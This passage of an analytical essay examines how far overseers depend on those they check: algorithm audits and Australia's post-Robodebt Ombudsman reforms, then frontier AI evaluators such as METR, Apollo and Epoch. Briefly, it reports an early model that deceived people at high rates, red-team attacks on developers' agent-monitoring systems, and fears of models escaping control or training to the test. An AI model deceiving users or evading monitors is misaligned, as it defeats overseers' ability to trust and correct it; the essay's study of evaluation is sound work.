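| Dutch National Ombudsman | Lower house; six years | State budget | Own | Legal right | Own | Own |

Formal independence does not predict very well which overseers got the right answer. The Council of State was more independent than almost any other body here, yet it was wrong for eight years. The Swedish inspectorate was right although it was part of the government. Even Second Sight, which the Post Office was paying to examine the Post Office itself, reached conclusions that the Post Office hated.

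The evidence overseers examined seems to have mattered more. The Swedish inspectorate had data on the people the model selected, the Dutch auditors tested particular systems, the ombudsman investigated what had happened to particular families, and Second Sight examined individual subpostmasters' cases. By contrast, the Council of State relied on the tax authority's own description of how it collected debts, and New York's task force spent most of its time discussing systems it had not seen. Seven cases cannot prove this, but Glenn's report on Robodebt fits the pattern.

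Formal independence did affect what happened to an overseer's findings. The Post Office could withhold Second Sight's last report, and New York's officials could hold out for vaguer recommendations. The owners criticised by the Dutch auditors, the ombudsman or the Swedish inspectorate could do neither, and had to answer the criticism in public or ignore it.

None of the seven cases meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires both intent and effect. The Council of State comes closest in the looser sense of a lasting tilt, since it followed the tax authority's reading in hundreds of rulings. But it ruled against the authority on other points, so prolonged deference describes it better. The Post Office tried to control its reviewer, Second Sight, and the evidence of intent is strong, but Second Sight resisted. The main problem there was blocked access, as it was in New York,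 where the city also chaired the reviewing body. The Swedish inspectorate and the Dutch ombudsman were independent but lacked power. More independence would not have helped either of them much, because both had already reached the right conclusion and the agencies were free to disregard it.

These seven cases illustrate several ways oversight can fail, but they are not a fair sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. Most are well known because a court, a parliamentary inquiry or journalists later exposed the system. A review that quietly led an agency to fix its software is unlikely to attract that attention, so successful oversight is probably more common than these cases suggest. There may also be captured overseers whose reports nobody has had reason to doubt. The Netherlands Court of Audit's nine algorithms are a partial exception because auditors chose them without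 waiting for a scandal, though not at random.

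## Have Australia's reforms made its overseers harder to steer?

Since Robodebt, Australia has given its Ombudsman stronger powers, and the office has reported on two more automated systems. One cancelled jobseekers' benefits, and the other helps decide how much care older people receive. The new reports are far blunter than Glenn's, although in the jobseeker case the department had already admitted the main problem.

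### Five recommendations and the failures behind them

Five of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The office's internal action plan, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (July 2023), separated those that needed legislation from those the office could carry out by changing its own investigations policy.

| Recommendation | Failure it answers | Route |
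|---|---|---|
| 21.1: officials must use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman | Officials read a request for legal advice narrowly and withheld the 2014 advice | Legislation, 2025 |
| 21.2: agencies must give investigators the facilities they need to search records | The office relied on the departments to search their own files | Legislation, 2025 |
| 21.3: an agency's lawyers should oversee its responses | Policy officials decided what the Ombudsman would see | Practice |
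| 21.4: the Ombudsman should log communications with agencies | Nobody recorded why the office accepted particular edits | Practice |
| 21.5: the power to refer questions should extend to the new review tribunal | Glenn did not refer the question of legality | Wider reform of the tribunal |

The changes to practice are modest. Under recommendation 21.3, an agency's legal division would have had the final say on a reply like the one DSS sent in February 2017. That might have helped, because Pulford's branch manager had read Macleod's request correctly and the policy staff had not. It would have helped less at DHS, whose lawyers sent process documents to the Ombudsman instead of their notes on averaging.

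The log is the only one of the five measures that covers the exchange of drafts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman planned to have investigators keep a "transparent record" of their communications with an agency, under a new policy due by August 2023. Such a record would help a later inquiry trace an edit, and staff who must write down why they accepted a change may accept fewer. But neither the recommendation nor the plan calls for publishing the log, so readers of an Ombudsman's report would still not know which words had come from the agency.

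### What the 2025 legislation changed

Parliament passed the legislation in early 2025. *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament (Fellows, 2024), describes it as a largely straightforward implementation of recommendations 21.1 and 21.2. The legislation went further than the recommendations in one respect, by applying the duty to assist to all of the Ombudsman's work, including preliminary inquiries and checks on whether an agency has carried out earlier recommendations.

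An official who fails in this duty may breach the public service's code of conduct and face disciplinary action. Misleading the Ombudsman could already breach the code, so the duty does little more to deter someone prepared to lie. It matters more for officials who, like Hurman, honestly persuade themselves that a request doesn't cover an awkward document. Groves told the Senate inquiry into the bill that it might encourage officials to ask "is there anything more we should draw to their attention?"

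The search power is the bigger change. Investigators could already enter an agency's premises and inspect documents. They can now also copy electronic records and search the agency's systems remotely, and anyone who fails to give them reasonable assistance commits an offence. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* (2025) includes a good argument for this from the Inspector-General of Taxation, who investigates complaints about the tax office. A request for documents depends on officials understanding it and searching properly, and it can miss important documents the investigator does not know exist. In 2017, a search of DSS's files might have turned up the 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which Macleod never saw.

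Investigators may search remotely only for a particular investigation, and must first give notice of the search and how long it will last. An agency can refuse remote access if it would pose an unacceptable security risk, but investigators can then inspect the records in person.

The government nearly introduced a larger exception in its explanatory notes to the bill, where it expected agencies to partition their systems so that the Ombudsman could reach only relevant information. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, objected that this would let agencies decide what was relevant, much as officials had in 2017. In *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures)* (Anderson, 2024), he asked for a clear statement that his staff could search independently. The committee supported him and the government agreed to the change, according to *Ombudsman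 armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat* (Brookes, 2025).

An education providers' association worried that investigators might read confidential records out of context and harm a student's valid complaint. That is possible, but investigators can more easily ask for an explanation of a record they have found than of one they don't know exists.

It is less certain whether the office will use the power. In 2017 it could already compel documents but relied on requests. Anderson does not expect remote searches to be routine, and wrote that "we use our formal powers when we need to". That is sensible in most cases, since constant searches would be costly and would damage relations with cooperative agencies. But the office may find it hard to recognise an agency's deception without a search.

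Brookes reports that the government also gave the office $2.3 million over four years for more inquiries, and $700,000 a year after that. Funding over the first four years averages $575,000 a year, less than the roughly $940,000 DHS agreed to pay PwC for a single review in 2017.

### Who words the findings now?

Neither the five recommendations nor the 2025 legislation specifies who may propose wording for an Ombudsman's findings, or when an agency may first see them. The Ombudsman Act already required the Ombudsman to let a department make submissions before criticising it in a report. That protects the department, but it does not stop investigators from sharing an outline before reaching their own conclusions, or from adopting the department's phrases.

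The office's practice seems to have improved. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), an internal briefing and reply released under freedom of information law, shows that Anderson sent the department his full draft on jobseeker payments on 30 June 2025 and gave it three weeks to answer. He asked for a list of factual errors and, separately, a formal response, on a template, that he would publish.

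The department's reply quotes his draft recommendations, so readers can compare some of them with the published text. The first two are identical apart from an abbreviation. The published report also kept the central conclusion, that two agencies had acted contrary to law. It kept a finding that they had taken too long to stop the cancellations, although the department's head had defended the timing at length. That finding was number six in the draft and number five in the published report, so the office rearranged or merged some findings. The department withheld the draft itself when it released the other papers, so outsiders cannot check what else changed.

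### The jobseeker cancellations

Australia's unemployed must usually apply for jobs and attend appointments to keep their benefits. The Targeted Compliance Framework gives them demerit points when they miss these obligations without a valid reason. People with enough points enter a penalty zone, where a first failure costs them one week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third ends their payment, and they must reapply and wait four weeks to get it back.

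Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to meet the obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. The employment department had developed this change, but neither it nor Services Australia, as DHS is now called, changed its systems and processes to match. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people had their payments cancelled without that consideration before the department paused such decisions in July 2024. Another 45 lost payments automatically under a different provision after the pause. The payments were already below the poverty line, and Anderson thought losing one could be catastrophic.

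He stated plainly that the cancellations were unlawful. He also found that the department's head had never created the digital protections that the 2022 legislation required. His seven recommendations included keeping the cancellations on hold until the systems complied with the law. The department accepted all seven, but said it would start consulting on the digital protections only after other reviews had finished.

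This was a much easier test than Robodebt. The department's staff told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the possible illegality in November 2024, and the department's head confirmed it in writing a week later, before Anderson's office had opened an investigation. Anderson did not have to overcome a false legal assurance. But the department had waited almost five months after the pause before telling his office, and he recommended quicker notice in future.

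The new powers applied to investigations already under way, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations describes supplying information on request and does not mention any searches of its systems. With its comments on the draft, it sent a chronology of the events before the pause, including facts that it said the investigation had missed. The duty to assist was meant to encourage this kind of voluntary disclosure. But the disclosure also suggests that investigators had not searched the relevant records themselves, and that they learned some of the history of the delay only after drafting a finding about it.

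Anderson widened his investigation, whereas Glenn had narrowed his. He announced the larger scope in June, after his staff had examined information from the agencies (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). The second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025), came out in December and covered compensation and the private employment firms that make many of the decisions about jobseekers. According to a summary by the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025), these firms were not properly recording people's circumstances, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations. ACOSS, a welfare group whose complaint had helped prompt the investigation, also criticised the lack of independent oversight of the firms, which receive $1.2 billion a year.

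The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that concerned it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). The government then announced $44 million, mostly for human decision-makers, with some compensation for people whose payments had been unlawfully cancelled. Welfare advocates criticised this response, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare* (2026).

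The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) to spend 2026 removing automated decisions wherever the law required a human to decide. The work was still going on in August 2026, when the department's *Announcements* page carried an update on returning the framework to "lawful administration". Progress was slow, but no minister could cite the Ombudsman's reports as proof that the system was lawful.

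### The aged-care algorithm and the missing auditor

The owner of the second system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, put up more resistance. An assessor enters information about an older person, and algorithms set the person's funding level and, for home care, their priority. Assessors cannot change the result, even if they think it clinically wrong. The tool came into use in November 2025 and drew hundreds of complaints. The Ombudsman's office first examined those complaints, not the tool itself, a distinction that critics thought bordered on the absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

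The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 did address the tool. It found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes the findings and the department's reply. The Ombudsman's main recommendation was to change the law so that officials could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. It argued elsewhere that using standard results shares out limited funds consistently and fairly.

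That argument has some force, since letting assessors override results freely could make assessments inconsistent again. But a uniform rule can also apply the same error to everyone, as averaging did. The department cited 22,000 live trials and more than 200,000 completed assessments in support of the tool. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. In 2017, Glenn had been much less critical of similar reassurances from DHS.

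However, the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often people received a wrong one. The department published information about one of the algorithms on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce its results. EconoTimes does not mention any use of the new search powers. The office avoided Glenn's mistake of vouching for calculations it had not properly tested, but nobody independent has established how accurate the tool is.

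In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical design, fairness, bias and ease of use. In Recommendation 17.1, it called for plain explanations, a clear route to review, and business rules open to independent experts. The government accepted both recommendations at least in principle in 2023. Three years later, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with either.

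That finding is a little odd when applied to recommendation 17.2, because a health department cannot create an auditor for the whole government. The recommendation is also weak as worded, since a government could satisfy it by considering the idea and rejecting it. In aged care, older people are therefore still waiting for a technical audit. The government has promised a review route for exceptional cases from January 2027 and an independent review of the tool's scoring, due in the first half of that year. A one-off review may well find errors, but it won't catch those that later software changes introduce.

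A Senate committee has since also called for legislation to let assessors overrule the tool, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). In 2017, ministers had used the Ombudsman's report to answer a critical Senate committee, but this time the Ombudsman and the committee agreed.

### The anti-corruption commission's own conflict

The NACC at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, though it eventually did so. In June 2024 it said that it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence, and that the public service's own disciplinary process already covered five of the six. Its Commissioner, Paul Brereton, had declared a past professional association with one of the six and delegated the decision to a deputy.

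Gail Furness, the Inspector who oversees the NACC, examined the decision after receiving hundreds of complaints. She reported in October 2024 that Brereton had remained closely involved before, during and after the meeting where it was made. She classed this as officer misconduct, a statutory term that can cover an honest mistake of law or fact, and did not find that he had acted dishonestly. Delegating the decision had made it formally independent, but it had little independence in practice because Brereton still helped shape it despite his conflict of interest.

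On Furness's recommendation, the NACC had an outsider, the former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle, reconsider the decision. He decided in February 2025 that there should be an investigation, and the NACC kept Brereton out of it. The investigation obtained new evidence and ended in the corruption findings against Wilson and Withnell. The original prediction that little new evidence would emerge was wrong, although nothing shows that Brereton's association caused the mistake.

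The repair worked because someone outside the NACC could examine its conduct and publish the result. The Ombudsman had no such outside examiner in 2017, and the government did not have to set up the Royal Commission that later exposed the drafts.

### Are the reforms enough?

When the NACC published its findings in March 2026, it considered the reforms made since the Royal Commission sufficient. Critics had already disputed this while parliament was considering the Ombudsman's new powers. Civil Liberties Australia called the amendments piecemeal, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee. The group argued that an ombudsman is effective only if the person in charge is tough and the agency is willing to change its mind, and that the bill guaranteed neither. The Greens wanted parliament to call for an end to punitive welfare rules as well, but their amendment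 failed.

Groves defended the bill as a small and sensible part of a larger set of reforms, which included a new review tribunal and a revived Administrative Review Council, which advises on administrative law. He is right that one statute should not have to solve everything. The NACC's confidence is also reasonable for the misconduct it investigated, because an official who hides a document from the Ombudsman now runs a greater risk. That confidence is harder to defend for automated systems, given what the Ombudsman found about the aged-care tool seven months later.

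Civil Liberties Australia also better explains what happened in 2017, because more documents would not have forced Glenn to publish his staff's doubts. The reforms mainly improve access to evidence, and do not change how the government appoints an Ombudsman or how long it can leave an acting one in the post.

Some of the office's performance targets could encourage caution. For 2023–24, the Commonwealth Ombudsman aimed to have agencies accept at least 75 per cent of its formal recommendations, and to have 65 per cent of the bodies it surveyed satisfied with its impartiality. The office could easily meet the first target by recommending only what agencies already intend to do. There is no sign of this in the aged-care report, whose main recommendation the department was unwilling to accept. But a less determined Ombudsman could still show a department an early outline, adopt the department's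 wording and leave out the staff's legal doubts, and the log recording all of this could stay in the office's files.

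## How far do private evaluators of frontier AI depend on the developers they test?

Private organisations that test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) need the developer's permission to see a model before release, and the developer sets the terms. These evaluators have no power comparable to that of Australia's Ombudsman, which can now copy a department's files without asking its staff to find them.

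The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether developers are on course to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive their users. Developers give both organisations access to things the public cannot see.

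### How an assessment runs

Evaluators need the developer's invitation to assess a model before deployment, because an unreleased model runs only on computers the developer controls. The developer may let them only send questions and read answers, or it may also share the model's written reasoning and internal documents. Time is usually short. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to Sato, a METR researcher. OpenAI released the model six days later, which would have left little time to act on a bad result.

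A developer may also use a model internally for months before selling it. METR has argued since January 2025 that this makes testing before release an inadequate safeguard. METR's *Updates* lists pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, but also reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and attempts to defeat the systems that two developers use to monitor their own agents.

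METR avoids the auditee-pays arrangement by relying mainly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. However, developers give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for use of their models. METR could presumably buy tokens for models already on sale, but only the developer can sell it access to an unreleased model. METR also recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the developers, as its founder Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, has explained.

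Confidentiality limits who can check the work. METR (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity in a February post on protecting secrets. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and even they use a codename when discussing it. If an assessment of such a model went unpublished, outsiders might never learn that it had taken place.

Developers then see the evaluator's draft. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic shared drafts of their reports with each other, and both revised their texts. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

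Developers' rights over the final text have varied. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it, a condition that applied to no other report on METR's website at the time. Sato listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to the interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers' internal agents, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic had a stronger right that October, when it could veto the whole text of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*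 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| METR's assessment | Developer's right over the text | Effect that METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Some redactions, none affecting the conclusions |
| Internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Each could withhold its non-public evidence | Nothing important redacted, except where noted |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
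| Speed of Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

Anthropic could veto anything in the October review but removed nothing. In November it had a narrower right to remove material, yet it removed far more. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that the developer will want to keep private, which probably explains the difference. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's risk report in October, while the November team had seen its research data.

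Sometimes the developer publishes the evaluator's findings. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, found that it deceived people at high rates, and advised against deploying that version even inside Anthropic. Readers learned this from Anthropic's account of its safety tests, where Anthropic also said it had largely dealt with the problem in later versions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, but it also got to decide whether to publish it.

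### Anthropic and the missing evidence

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the November assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

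Readers may be able to check only part of the evidence behind an evaluation if the developer can redact it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research.

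The remaining public evidence was mainly an index of benchmark scores. In METR's preferred analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a small acceleration or a very large one, and METR settled on a figure near two partly because of material that nobody else may see.

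Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a rival would learn a lot from knowing which parts of the research had sped up and why. But Anthropic could also use the same right to hide something embarrassing, and an outsider could not tell which it had done. Even so, METR published its main conclusions and described what was missing. Glenn's 2017 report on Robodebt had the opposite defect. It included the facts about averaging in an appendix but drew no conclusion about the law.

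A less conspicuous episode may matter more. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An evaluator can describe the gap a redaction leaves, but here there was no finding to redact, because Anthropic had kept control over whether METR could pursue the question.

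METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statement, in its August risk report, that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

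Anthropic's wording was defensible given its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold. The omission mattered because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. Only someone with both versions could have compared them, which is a good argument for the access that METR had accepted restrictions to get.

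The terms have since loosened somewhat. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get access much like an employee's and publish its own results. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the team has six members, that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works on the developer's equipment, under permissions the developer grants, will find operational independence hard to achieve. PwC's consultants likewise worked in DHS's offices in 2017, and by April one of them was asking whose message they were selling.

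### OpenAI's dismissals and the FrontierMath contract

An evaluator inside a company still depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides give different reasons. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the researchers' having or voicing safety concerns played any part in the dismissals.

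The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still give it material without permission. Judging them would require knowing what the researchers passed on and what they were allowed to pass on. Either way, colleagues who saw three people lose their jobs in such a dispute have a reason to tell evaluators only what a manager has cleared. If they do, evaluators would be in the same position as the Dutch Council of State, which heard about debt collection only from the tax authority's representatives.

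METR still published work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced them, METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

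In an earlier case, the trouble came from a developer's funding and a promise of confidentiality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. It did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper only after that announcement.

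The funding came to wider public attention in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. TechCrunch then reported the dispute. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted a mistake and explained that the contract had barred disclosure until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch was keeping some problems back as a check.

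None of this proves that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10 per cent, well below the one OpenAI had announced. Both the model and the set of problems differed from those in OpenAI's December test, which could explain the gap. Epoch's willingness to publish the lower score suggests that OpenAI's money did not influence its results. The secrecy about the funding did more damage, because for weeks readers judged OpenAI's score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

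### Who designs the test and who can run it

METR has its own funding and Epoch had its own test problems, but both relied on developers for something else. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes such dependence by separating design authority (what to test, how to score it and who writes up the findings) from infrastructure authority (control over computing power, data, funding and access to models). A grant counts as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will. Free credits from a cloud company or developer count as only partial control.

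Adan and colleagues classified twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, carried out between late 2022 and 2025, and then the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests. They found four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | African projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, at least in part | Others | 4 | Kenya's institute in two joint tests |
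| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | 5 | AfroBench, covering 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | 3 | Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests in Uganda |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | 0 | The EU AI Office in a joint test |

Among the African projects, those that controlled their design but not their infrastructure were at most partly independent. An African research community designed Uhura, a benchmark of truthfulness and scientific knowledge translated from English tests, but ran OpenAI's models on free credits from OpenAI. IrokoBench, another language benchmark, relied on five separate short-term sources of computing. Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird had a foundation grant, and a South African study of sentiment in text combined university hardware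 with rented computing and had no outside funding.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The twelve projects are also not a representative sample, since they are the ones with enough public documentation to study. But equipment was not always the obstacle. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the African contributors had no documented part in the design or analysis.

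In the joint tests, the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. The lead institutes also ran the models in all three exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025. Kenya moved from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented role in running models either. Both countries may have agreed to specialise, but we cannot tell from published papers.

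The arrangement may have made the automated scoring less reliable. In the July 2025 test, the scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya, whose staff could best have spotted errors in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues cannot show that the division of control caused the errors.

They have not yet applied the framework to third-party evaluators in rich countries. By their definitions, METR would do well on design and money, but it would be only partly independent because a developer can withdraw METR's tokens and access to unreleased models at any time. METR also has access before release, when a finding can still affect the decision, and none of the African projects documents such access.

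### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require outside evaluators. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice as a way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer looks early for a suitable evaluator and fails to find one. Signing is voluntary, and the developer appoints the evaluator.

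California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 after amendments that brought it close to the Californian law, also lets developers decide whether to hire an evaluator and which one. These rules are complicated enough that METR has written a guide to them for developers' staff, listed in its *Notes*.

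SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators, so an employee who tells METR something without permission cannot rely on it, even if the same information would be protected in a letter to the attorney general.

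Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but a company that makes this pledge still chooses its own auditor or evaluator.

### What evaluators get in return

Evaluators can argue that refusing these terms would leave the public with less information. No law yet gives METR a right to enter a developer's premises, and Anthropic gave it data on training, unreleased models and forecasts that METR called unprecedented. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of having the assessment at all. He also suggests that Congress demand the full version, using a power that evaluators lack.

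Evaluators can also point to findings that were unfavorable to developers. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence about risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions. In March, METR also found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, seven months before it published its similar results about OpenAI.

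The May review is better evidence of independence than the November estimate because it found that Anthropic had reasoned badly, a conclusion the company would find harder to welcome. The November estimate found that AI is advancing very quickly, which does not necessarily embarrass Anthropic, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly named the same acceleration as his first concern in September.

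Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

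Kwak would expect regulators to absorb an industry's outlook under these conditions. If METR has absorbed the developers' outlook, the published reviews suggest that this has not made it reluctant to criticise them. It could still affect which risks METR thinks worth studying, and readers could not detect that from reviews that agree with a developer on the main danger. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR's access does depend on Anthropic's consent.

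In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and their training may have taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra concludes that more evidence has to become public so that other researchers can work out a good standard. The auditors who tested Dutch government algorithms in 2022 had published their requirements a year earlier. METR has no such standard to apply, so its conclusions depend more on judgement, and redactions do more harm than in an ordinary audit.

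METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. So far it has criticised redactions and kept its access. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the immediate risk was low, and nobody knows how a developer would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened to stop a release.

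## Can a government body test AI independently of a government that promotes it?

A state can pass a law requiring developers to hand over their models, whereas METR has to negotiate for access. It can also hire testers with security clearances and pay them without relying on donations or free tokens. But the governments that test frontier AI also want their countries to build it, use it and profit from it. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the country as being in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." A testing body inside such a government needs to be independent of both the developers and the politicians who have promised that the technology will succeed.

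### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Late that year it published two reports with its British counterpart, one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1.

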